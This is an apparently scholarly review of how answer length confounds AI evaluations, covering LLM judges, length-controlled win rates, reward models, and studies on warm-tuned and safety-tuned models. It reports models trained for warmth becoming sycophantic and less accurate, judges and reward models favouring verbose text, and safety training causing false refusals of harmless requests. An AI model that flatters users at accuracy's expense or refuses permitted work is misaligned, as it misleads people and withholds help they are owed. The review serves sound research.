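The main evidence that the correction improves AlpacaEval is that its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The comparison covered 38 models, and the increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

If the increase is real, the corrected ranking is closer to the voters' ranking, but the voters may still care about length. If they favoured long answers as much as the judge does, removing the preference from the judge's scores would tend to make the two rankings less similar. An increase in agreement suggests that the judge's preference was stronger than the voters', or that some developers had tuned their models to the judge.

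Earlier evidence also suggested that judges favoured length more than people did. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people who had chosen between pairs of dialogues. They defined verbosity bias as

bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

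A positive value means the judge favours long answers more than people do. The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The people in this dataset also tended to choose longer answers, so even a judge with a bias of zero could favour them.

Human preferences can also conflict with accuracy, so a score that closely matches them can be a poor guide to whether answers are correct. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made language-model judges more reliable on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found no correlation between judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

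### AdapAlpaca and useful length

Another way to correct for length is to compare answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a version of AlpacaEval that does this, called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range.

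Hu and colleagues first tested whether the judge rewards length that adds nothing. When they pasted each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times in a row, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to ordinary ones. Asking for more complete answers, however, raised the win rate. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in an answer. If so, a correction that removes the effect of length also removes some of the credit for useful content.

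They then asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Win rate | Concise | Detailed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original references | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Judge, original references | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, references of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
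| Judge, references of similar length | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did. Hu and colleagues see the large gaps between the length-controlled figures and the human votes as a flaw in the regression method. But people voted on the answers at their natural lengths, whereas the regression predicts the result at equal length, so the two figures should differ if people care about length.

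The comparison with AdapAlpaca is fairer, because both methods are meant to remove the difference in length. They agree closely on the detailed prompt but differ by about seven points on the concise prompt and eight on the enhanced one. The regression shows no improvement from the enhanced prompt, although both people and the judge preferred its answers to references of similar length. It probably counted some of the improvement in content as an effect of length. The two methods also need not agree exactly, because AlpacaEval's correction holds length at the baseline's level and AdapAlpaca holds it at the tested model's.

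AdapAlpaca puts a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer in the same range, so the concise answers may still have been much shorter than their references. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the references to set lengths, and a reference that has to fill 800 words may contain padding that makes it easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

Even so, the method can show how much of an apparent improvement depends on longer answers. Hu and colleagues used it on TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%. With the original references, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With references similar in length to the models' answers, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, about 68% to 84% of the original gains.

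### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced its own correction, called style control, in August 2024. According to its *Does style matter?* (2024), users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, the marks used to format headings, lists and bold text.

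Rankings based on paired votes commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ[β_A − β_B + Σ_k c_k × (difference in style feature k)]

The coefficients c_k show how much voters favour each feature, such as length or the number of headings. The β values rank the models as if their answers had the same style. The approach resembles AlpacaEval's, but it corrects for the preferences of human voters rather than those of a language-model judge. It also uses the same coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each one.

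Long answers often have more headings and lists, so a regression that included length but not formatting could attribute the appeal of the formatting to the number of words.

Arena, as the site is now called, has since extended the method to include the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers, and the same caution applies to length.

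Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that also uses human votes and the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking controls for length, markdown and loading time, the last because users may lose patience with a slow model.

### Judges in 2026

Two recent studies appear to conflict on whether judges still favour long answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human verdicts. They found almost no verbosity bias in any of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges and found that some clearly favoured longer answers, while one slightly favoured shorter ones.

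Newer judges can't explain the disagreement, because all five of Soumik's models were also among the 21. The table compares the results for these five. The last column gives Soumik's results when the judge had to reason step by step and score the answers on several criteria, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Judge | Norman and colleagues' correlation | Soumik's score, simple prompt | Soumik's score, detailed prompt |
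|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. None of the 21 values reached 0.011. But they did not hold quality constant, so this measure can miss a preference for length. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when it is longer, but only 75% of the time when it is shorter. If the longer answer is better in about 36% of pairs, the judge will choose the longer answer half of the time. Its verdicts will then show no overall association with length, although its error rate is five times as high when the better answer is shorter.

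The correlations are also surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically produce a value about 0.02 above or below zero, and all 21 results are closer to zero than that. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results could all be small together. The calculation might also be responsible, because each pair was shown in both orders, and an analysis that reversed the length difference but not the verdict would cancel almost any association. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single judging prompt and that their result does not show that verbosity bias has disappeared in general.

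Soumik held quality roughly constant instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and a longer version of each, averaging 178 words, that was supposed to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

The result depends on whether the extra text was worthless. A judge would be right to prefer an expansion that explained a point more clearly, or to prefer the original if the expansion buried the point in filler. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by their actual lengths. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each score is up to about 0.28. The preference for length is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude's slight preference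 for shorter answers could be due to chance.

To check whether the judges could recognise useful length, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. With the simple prompt, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. They could recognise missing content, but some also rewarded text that added little.

The scores also depended on the judge's instructions. The detailed prompt moved those of GPT-4o and Claude from slightly negative to positive. In a separate test on MT-Bench, the same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt that makes a judge agree more often with people may therefore also make it favour longer answers, possibly because people favour them too.

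### Reward models

Reward models, which score answers during training, can be biased towards longer answers. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had ten of them score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming more correct. For each problem they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often a reward model gave the correct answer a higher score than the incorrect one.

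| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Correct answer verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this could create a bias against them.

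A verbose rewrite may also be a worse answer, because the extra text can make a solution harder to follow. That could justify scoring it below the concise version, but it is a poor reason to prefer a wrong answer.

The direction of the bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, a mixed benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety tasks, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated positively with length (0.27), although the model penalised verbose mathematics answers. This correlation, like Norman and colleagues', does not control for quality, so the longer answers on RewardBench 2 may have been better.

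### Fitting a correction to the judge

A length correction that works for one judge can bias the results from another. In the earlier example with φ = 1, a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer won 68% of comparisons against an equally good rival, and the correction brought this back to 50%. If an evaluator applied the same correction to a judge with no preference for length, the longer-answering model's win rate would drop from 50% to 32%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that its rival was better.

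Fein and colleagues fitted their correction to each reward model separately. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations for verbose and concise correct answers as the direction that represents length, and removed the component in that direction before the model calculated its score. As the last column of the table above shows, AllenAI-Llama-8B's success rate with verbose answers rose by 19 percentage points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's rose by only two. DeBERTa's fell to about chance, so nearly all of its apparent success with verbose answers had come from length.

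The type of task also matters. When Fein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts, they estimated a new direction from prompts of that kind instead of reusing the one from mathematics. This reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

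A correction can also go out of date without any visible change in the evaluation. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. An evaluator who uses such a model as a judge would need to re-estimate how length affects its judgements after an update. The same applies after a change to the judging prompt, since Soumik's results show that the prompt alone can shift a judge's preference.

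## Experimental designs that separate length from behaviour

Corrections such as the length-controlled win rate adjust for length after a model has answered. Researchers can also control length beforehand, by changing the training text or the instructions. A study of friendly chatbots used both kinds of control.

### Warm training and error rates

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound friendly makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 answers in a warmer tone while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

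The original and warm models answered open-ended questions on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo), and GPT-4o judged the answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. Their answers also averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, so brevity might have caused some of the errors.

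When the researchers added response length to their regression, the effect of warm training fell from 7.43 points to 6.99. Longer answers had slightly lower error rates, by 0.32 percentage points per 100 characters. At that rate, a difference of 143 characters would lower the effect by 0.46 points, which is close to the actual drop of 0.44. By this calculation, length accounts for about 6% of the extra errors.

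Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the gap. They are probably right, but the 6% is less certain than it looks.

### The adjustment for length

Training changed the length of the answers, so length is a mediator in this experiment. The 6.99 points are a controlled direct effect only if nothing else influences both length and errors, but question difficulty probably does. The regression controlled for differences between tasks and between models, but not between individual questions.

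Suppose that adding 100 characters to each answer prevents 2 errors per 100 answers, but that questions that draw answers 100 characters longer are also 1.7 points more error-prone. The regression would then show a benefit of only 0.3 points per 100 characters. Length would actually account for 2.9 of the 7.43 points, compared with the estimated 0.44.

Even so, length is unlikely to explain everything, because 100 extra characters would then have to prevent 5.2 errors per 100 answers, about 16 times the estimate.

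A single slope also describes the effect of length only crudely. A trivia answer may be complete after one name, while a medical answer may need several sentences, so cutting 143 characters could harm the answer in one task but not in another. Fitting a separate slope for each task would help account for this difference.

The judge's instructions may also have favoured long answers. The instructions, given in full in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, told the judge to mark an answer correct if any part of it agreed with the reference answer, even if the answer was wordy and took a while to get to that part. A longer answer has more chances to include the right fact. The judge agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 answers and with another on 86.0%, but the preprint does not report agreement separately for short and long answers.

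The researchers limited answers to 300 tokens, roughly 1,200 characters of English. The original models averaged 877 characters, so they probably reached the limit fairly often, and the true difference in length may be larger than 143 characters.

### Refusals in the warmth study

Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from the error rates, except on Disinfo, where they counted a refusal as correct. They identified refusals by phrase matching. In 14,000 MedQA answers from each version of Llama-70B, this method flagged 633 refusals from the original and 50 from the warm version.

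If the researchers had removed only those answers, they would have compared the two versions on different questions. The original may have declined the hardest questions, while the warm version answered them and got many wrong. The warm version would then look worse partly because it attempted more questions.

The published totals suggest that the researchers avoided this problem. The ten models gave 446,750 answers in total, and the preprint's analysis covers 439,960 of them. The 6,790 missing answers are almost twice the 3,625 refusals outside Disinfo, as expected if the researchers dropped a question for both versions whenever either refused it.

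Dropping both answers keeps the questions the same but hides a change in how often the model answers. The warm Llama-70B answered about 580 more medical questions than the original, and the error rate leaves out nearly all of those answers. If many of them were wrong, the study understates the harm. Someone who considers a refusal as bad as a wrong answer would instead conclude that the study overstates the harm. If the original's error rate on MedQA was 35%, the top of the range the researchers report across tasks, counting refusals as errors would shrink the gap for this model by nearly three points.

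The effect on the overall result is small. Across the five models and the three tasks, phrase matching found refusals in 1.1% of the original models' answers and 0.6% of the warm models' answers. But on TruthfulQA, it flagged more answers from the warm Mistral-Small (261) than from the original (94). Some of these may not be refusals, because the list of phrases included "I can't", which also matches expressions of sympathy such as "I can't imagine how hard this is".

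### Cold training and warm system prompts

Fine-tuning on these conversations might have raised error rates regardless of tone. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the rewritten answers and fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the result. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of test conditions.

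The researchers also gave the original versions of the same three models a system prompt that asked for warmth. The preprint has detailed results for two of them. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on plain questions and on questions where the user stated a wrong belief.

| Treatment | Llama-70B, plain | Llama-70B, wrong belief | Qwen-32B, plain | Qwen-32B, wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
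| Warm fine-tuning | −4.8 | −4.5 | −9.7 | −13.2 |
| Warm system prompt | +4.4 | +0.5 | −4.1 | −9.3 |
| Cold fine-tuning | +7.1 | +5.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The system prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by less than fine-tuning did, and it raised Llama's accuracy on plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the prompt's effects as smaller and less consistent. This doesn't establish that fine-tuning is inherently more harmful, because the prompted models may also have been less warm than the fine-tuned ones.

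The cold models could also have served as a control for length. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the cold training answers concise, so the cold models may have written even less than the warm ones. If they did, their steady accuracy would be strong evidence that brevity did not cause the warm models' errors. But the article does not report the cold models' response lengths, and the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold training answers may differ in more than warmth.

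### Refusal statements and reasons of equal length

Researchers can match the length of training text more closely by editing it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, did this to find out why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 answers to unsafe requests. They divided each of the 256 answers into a statement of refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request.

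Models trained on rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on statements alone. But the rationales averaged 361 characters and the statements only 89, so the extra length might have caused the difference. Kim and Kim therefore trained another version on only the first sentence of each rationale, which brought the average down to 98 characters.

The table shows how often each version refused harmless requests from XSTest. The column headings give the average length of the safety answers used in training.

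| Model | Statement only (89 characters) | One-sentence rationale (98) | Full rationale (361) | Statement and rationale (457) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 26% | 29% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 30% | 25% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 31% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 31% | 35% | 63% |

Training on one-sentence rationales led to far fewer false refusals than training on bare statements of almost the same length. Cutting the rationales to about a quarter of their length moved false-refusal rates up or down by only one to five points. Results were similar on OKTest, a second set of harmless requests, with false-refusal rates of 44% to 56% after training on statements and 22% to 36% after training on one-sentence rationales. Models trained on one-sentence rationales still complied with at most 5% of the requests in either of two harmful test sets.

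In another experiment, Kim and Kim kept length fixed by moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the training answer to the middle or the end, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Llama's false-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 61% to 42% with the statement in the middle and to 40% with it at the end. Mistral's fell from 51% to 43% and 40%, respectively. Both the order of the text and its content therefore affect false refusals.

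The wording of the refusal explains only part of the effect. When Kim and Kim began each rationale with "Thank you for asking!", a short phrase that contains no refusal, Llama's false-refusal rate still rose from 29% to 56%. They suggest that a model can learn to associate any fixed opening with the behaviour that follows it in training. Replacing the usual refusal statement with 15 different wordings lowered the rate for three of the four models, but it remained above the rate for rationales alone.

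These experiments control the length of the training text but not the length of the models' answers. Longer answers have more room for a disclaimer, which could affect the measured refusal rate on harmless requests. The judge for these requests counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it also gave the requested information. The judge agreed well with human raters, who used the same strict rule, but this check covered only answers from Llama trained on full rationales, so the judge's accuracy on the other versions is less certain.

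### Identity language in safety training

Matching length is harder when the subject of a whole text changes. *Beyond Creed*, which compared different wordings for safety training, attempted this. Another model wrote the training answers under different system prompts, all based on the same safety rules. One prompt listed plain rules. Another described a faith called the Borrowed Spark, with commandments from a fictional saint. A third was meant to imitate the creed's tone and length without its references to identity.

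Each training set had 130 examples. The table shows the refusal rates on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Creed with added self-descriptions | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Matched text without identity language | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

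Removing the identity language from the creed raised the refusal rate in all three models. The rate should have fallen if that language were why the creed worked. The same logic underlies the CautionCorp control, which kept SafeFirst's cautious style but dropped its business motive.

The result doesn't show why the matched text worked so well. Answers under the matched text tended to be more concise and direct than those under the creed, so the match in length and tone was incomplete. The difference in length may be small, as in one published example where the creed answer has 79 words and the matched answer has 72. The matched system prompt also kept some language about identity, such as "my role" and "my purpose".

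The study did not test refusals of harmless requests, so the higher refusal rates could also reflect a general tendency to refuse. The paper argues that stable scores on two multiple-choice tests rule this out. But Epifantsev and colleagues found that multiple-choice formats can suppress refusals, so a model could refuse many ordinary requests without losing points on such tests.

### Controls on the length of answers

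Controls on training text can't guarantee that two models will write equally long answers. Researchers have several ways to control the answers themselves:

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Length, by statistical prediction | The estimate, if hidden causes affect length and behaviour or the assumed curve is wrong |
| Matching | Length within each compared pair | The sample, which loses refusals and unusual answers |
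| Length-matched prompts | The requested length | Content and reasoning, if the instruction changes more than length |
| Equal response caps | The maximum length | Endings, especially those of the wordier model |
| Rewriting to equal length | The length of the text that the judge scores | Facts, caveats and refusals, if the rewriter changes them |

Regression takes the fewest resources of these methods because it needs no new answers. The result is easier to assess if researchers also report how steep the slope would have to be to remove the whole effect, as in the calculation for the warmth study.

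Matching by length avoids assuming a particular curve but can discard most of the data. Suppose two versions average 877 and 734 characters, each with a standard deviation of 300. If the lengths follow normal distributions and are unrelated within a question, only about 13% of the pairs will differ by 75 characters or less. The remaining pairs may come from an unusual group of questions.

Han's test of investment warnings is an example of length-matched prompts. The system prompt contained a neutral length instruction, with targets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters, and the token limit was high enough not to cut off any answers.

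The wording of a brevity instruction can affect more than length. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts for short answers to test the causal effect of length. Its prompt for school mathematics specifies a solution in under 50 words and "only the essential calculation steps". The second requirement could change how a model works through the problem, so any change in accuracy may come from that as well as from the shorter answer.

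Giving every model the same token cap, such as HarmBench's 512, still lets answers differ in length and cuts more text from the wordier model. A cap works best when it is high enough that almost no answer reaches it.

Rewriting answers to a different length can show whether the judge's score depends on length. It can't show whether length caused the model's errors or refusals, because those occurred before the rewriting. The same rewriter should process all answers from both conditions, including those that already have the right length, because a rewriter can improve or damage any text. People should then check whether facts and refusals survived, and whether the rewritten answers have the right length, since the failed expansions in Soumik's experiment show that they may not.

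Another check is to test several prompts that change length in different directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measures how varied models' answers are. Five rewordings changed the median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the baseline, and all five made answers more varied. The largest gain came from a prompt that shortened answers by about 26%, so a simple tendency for longer answers to be more varied can't explain the pattern. Length may still contribute, because the gains tended to be larger where answers were shorter.

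### A two-by-two comparison of prompting and fine-tuning

To compare a system prompt with fine-tuning, a researcher needs four conditions: the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the prompt. The warmth study reports all of these except the fine-tuned model with the prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt adds anything after training.

If R is the rate of the behaviour under study, the interaction between the prompt and training is

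interaction = R(both) − R(prompt only) − R(training only) + R(neither)

An interaction of zero means the prompt changes the rate by the same number of percentage points before and after training. The table gives invented results for 1,000 harmful requests.

| Condition | Refusal rate | Refusal length, tokens | Compliance length, tokens | Mean length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 90 | 400 | 276 |
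| Prompt only | 70% | 40 | 250 | 103 |
| Training only | 75% | 120 | 420 | 195 |
| Both | 80% | 60 | 260 | 100 |

The prompt raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points in the original model and by 5 in the fine-tuned one, so the interaction is −25 points. The prompt shortens both refusals and compliant answers, while training makes both slightly longer. This is not visible in the overall mean lengths, because training also produces more refusals, which are short.

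All four conditions should use the same questions, sampling settings and response cap. The researcher should record how many answers the cap cut off and, if possible, repeat the training with several random seeds. A neutral system prompt of similar length is a better baseline than an empty one, since a fine-tuned model may respond to the presence of any system prompt. Similarly, a control model fine-tuned on neutral answers of similar length helps separate the effects of the training content from those of fine-tuning in general.

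The judge also needs checking in each condition and at different lengths. One could sort the answers into short, medium and long, then have people label 50 answers from each group in each condition, 600 in total, without knowing which condition they came from. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the answers in a group, 50 labels give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is enough to detect a large length bias but not a small one. Some groups may contain almost only refusals, which is worth reporting.

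The researcher should report the unadjusted effects first. The researcher can then estimate the effects at equal length by repeating all four conditions with the same neutral length instruction, using at least two target lengths. The instruction should go in the user's message so that it doesn't alter the system prompt under test. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's response to length instructions, as the window-shifting experiment showed, so the report should include the actual answer lengths. A regression on the original answers can provide a further check.

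### Safety prompts and safety tuning

A student on a Harvard course in AI alignment compared a prompted model with a safety-tuned one. Both were reasoning models with about eight billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1. One had no extensive safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had been trained further to refuse harmful requests. The student ran each model with no system prompt and with each of seven system prompts, which were a short "minimal" prompt, a list of principles, a longer list of rules, and their combinations.

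The safety test used 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for false refusals, and the student ran it three times with new samples. With a suitable prompt, the untuned model's refusal rate on harmful requests came within 5% of RealSafe's. Its false-refusal rate was about half of RealSafe's on a hard subset of the harmless requests and a tenth to a fifth of RealSafe's on the rest. The student concluded, with reservations, that prompting may work better than RealSafe's safety training.

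The experiment crosses prompts with models, so it contains all four conditions of the two-by-two design. The total effect of a prompt within each model is easy to interpret, apart from sampling error. Each prompt greatly increased the untuned model's refusals of harmful requests.

The comparison between the two models is weaker because they differ in more than safety training. The untuned model was built on Qwen3-8B and RealSafe on Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the difference in refusals could come from the underlying models. The interaction is also hard to estimate because RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hard harmless requests, and a prompt could hardly raise that rate.

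The minimal prompt told the model to "refuse briefly" and to be concise, while the rules told it to explain every refusal and avoid terse ones. The prompts therefore differed in the refusal length they requested as well as in their safety content. The student did not report response lengths, so readers cannot tell whether the difference in length affected the scoring.

The response cap affected the test of general ability, which used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The untuned model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and in one case it had already found the right answer when the limit stopped it. Much of RealSafe's large advantage on this test therefore came from its shorter output. Both models were most accurate with the minimal prompt, perhaps because it asked for concision, which helped more answers finish within the cap.

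If the same limit applied to the safety test, it may have cut off some of the untuned model's responses before the model could refuse. Counting the unfinished responses and measuring refusals and compliant answers separately would show how much the limit affected the results. Isolating the effect of safety training would also require an untuned model built on Llama. The student identified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the closer match.
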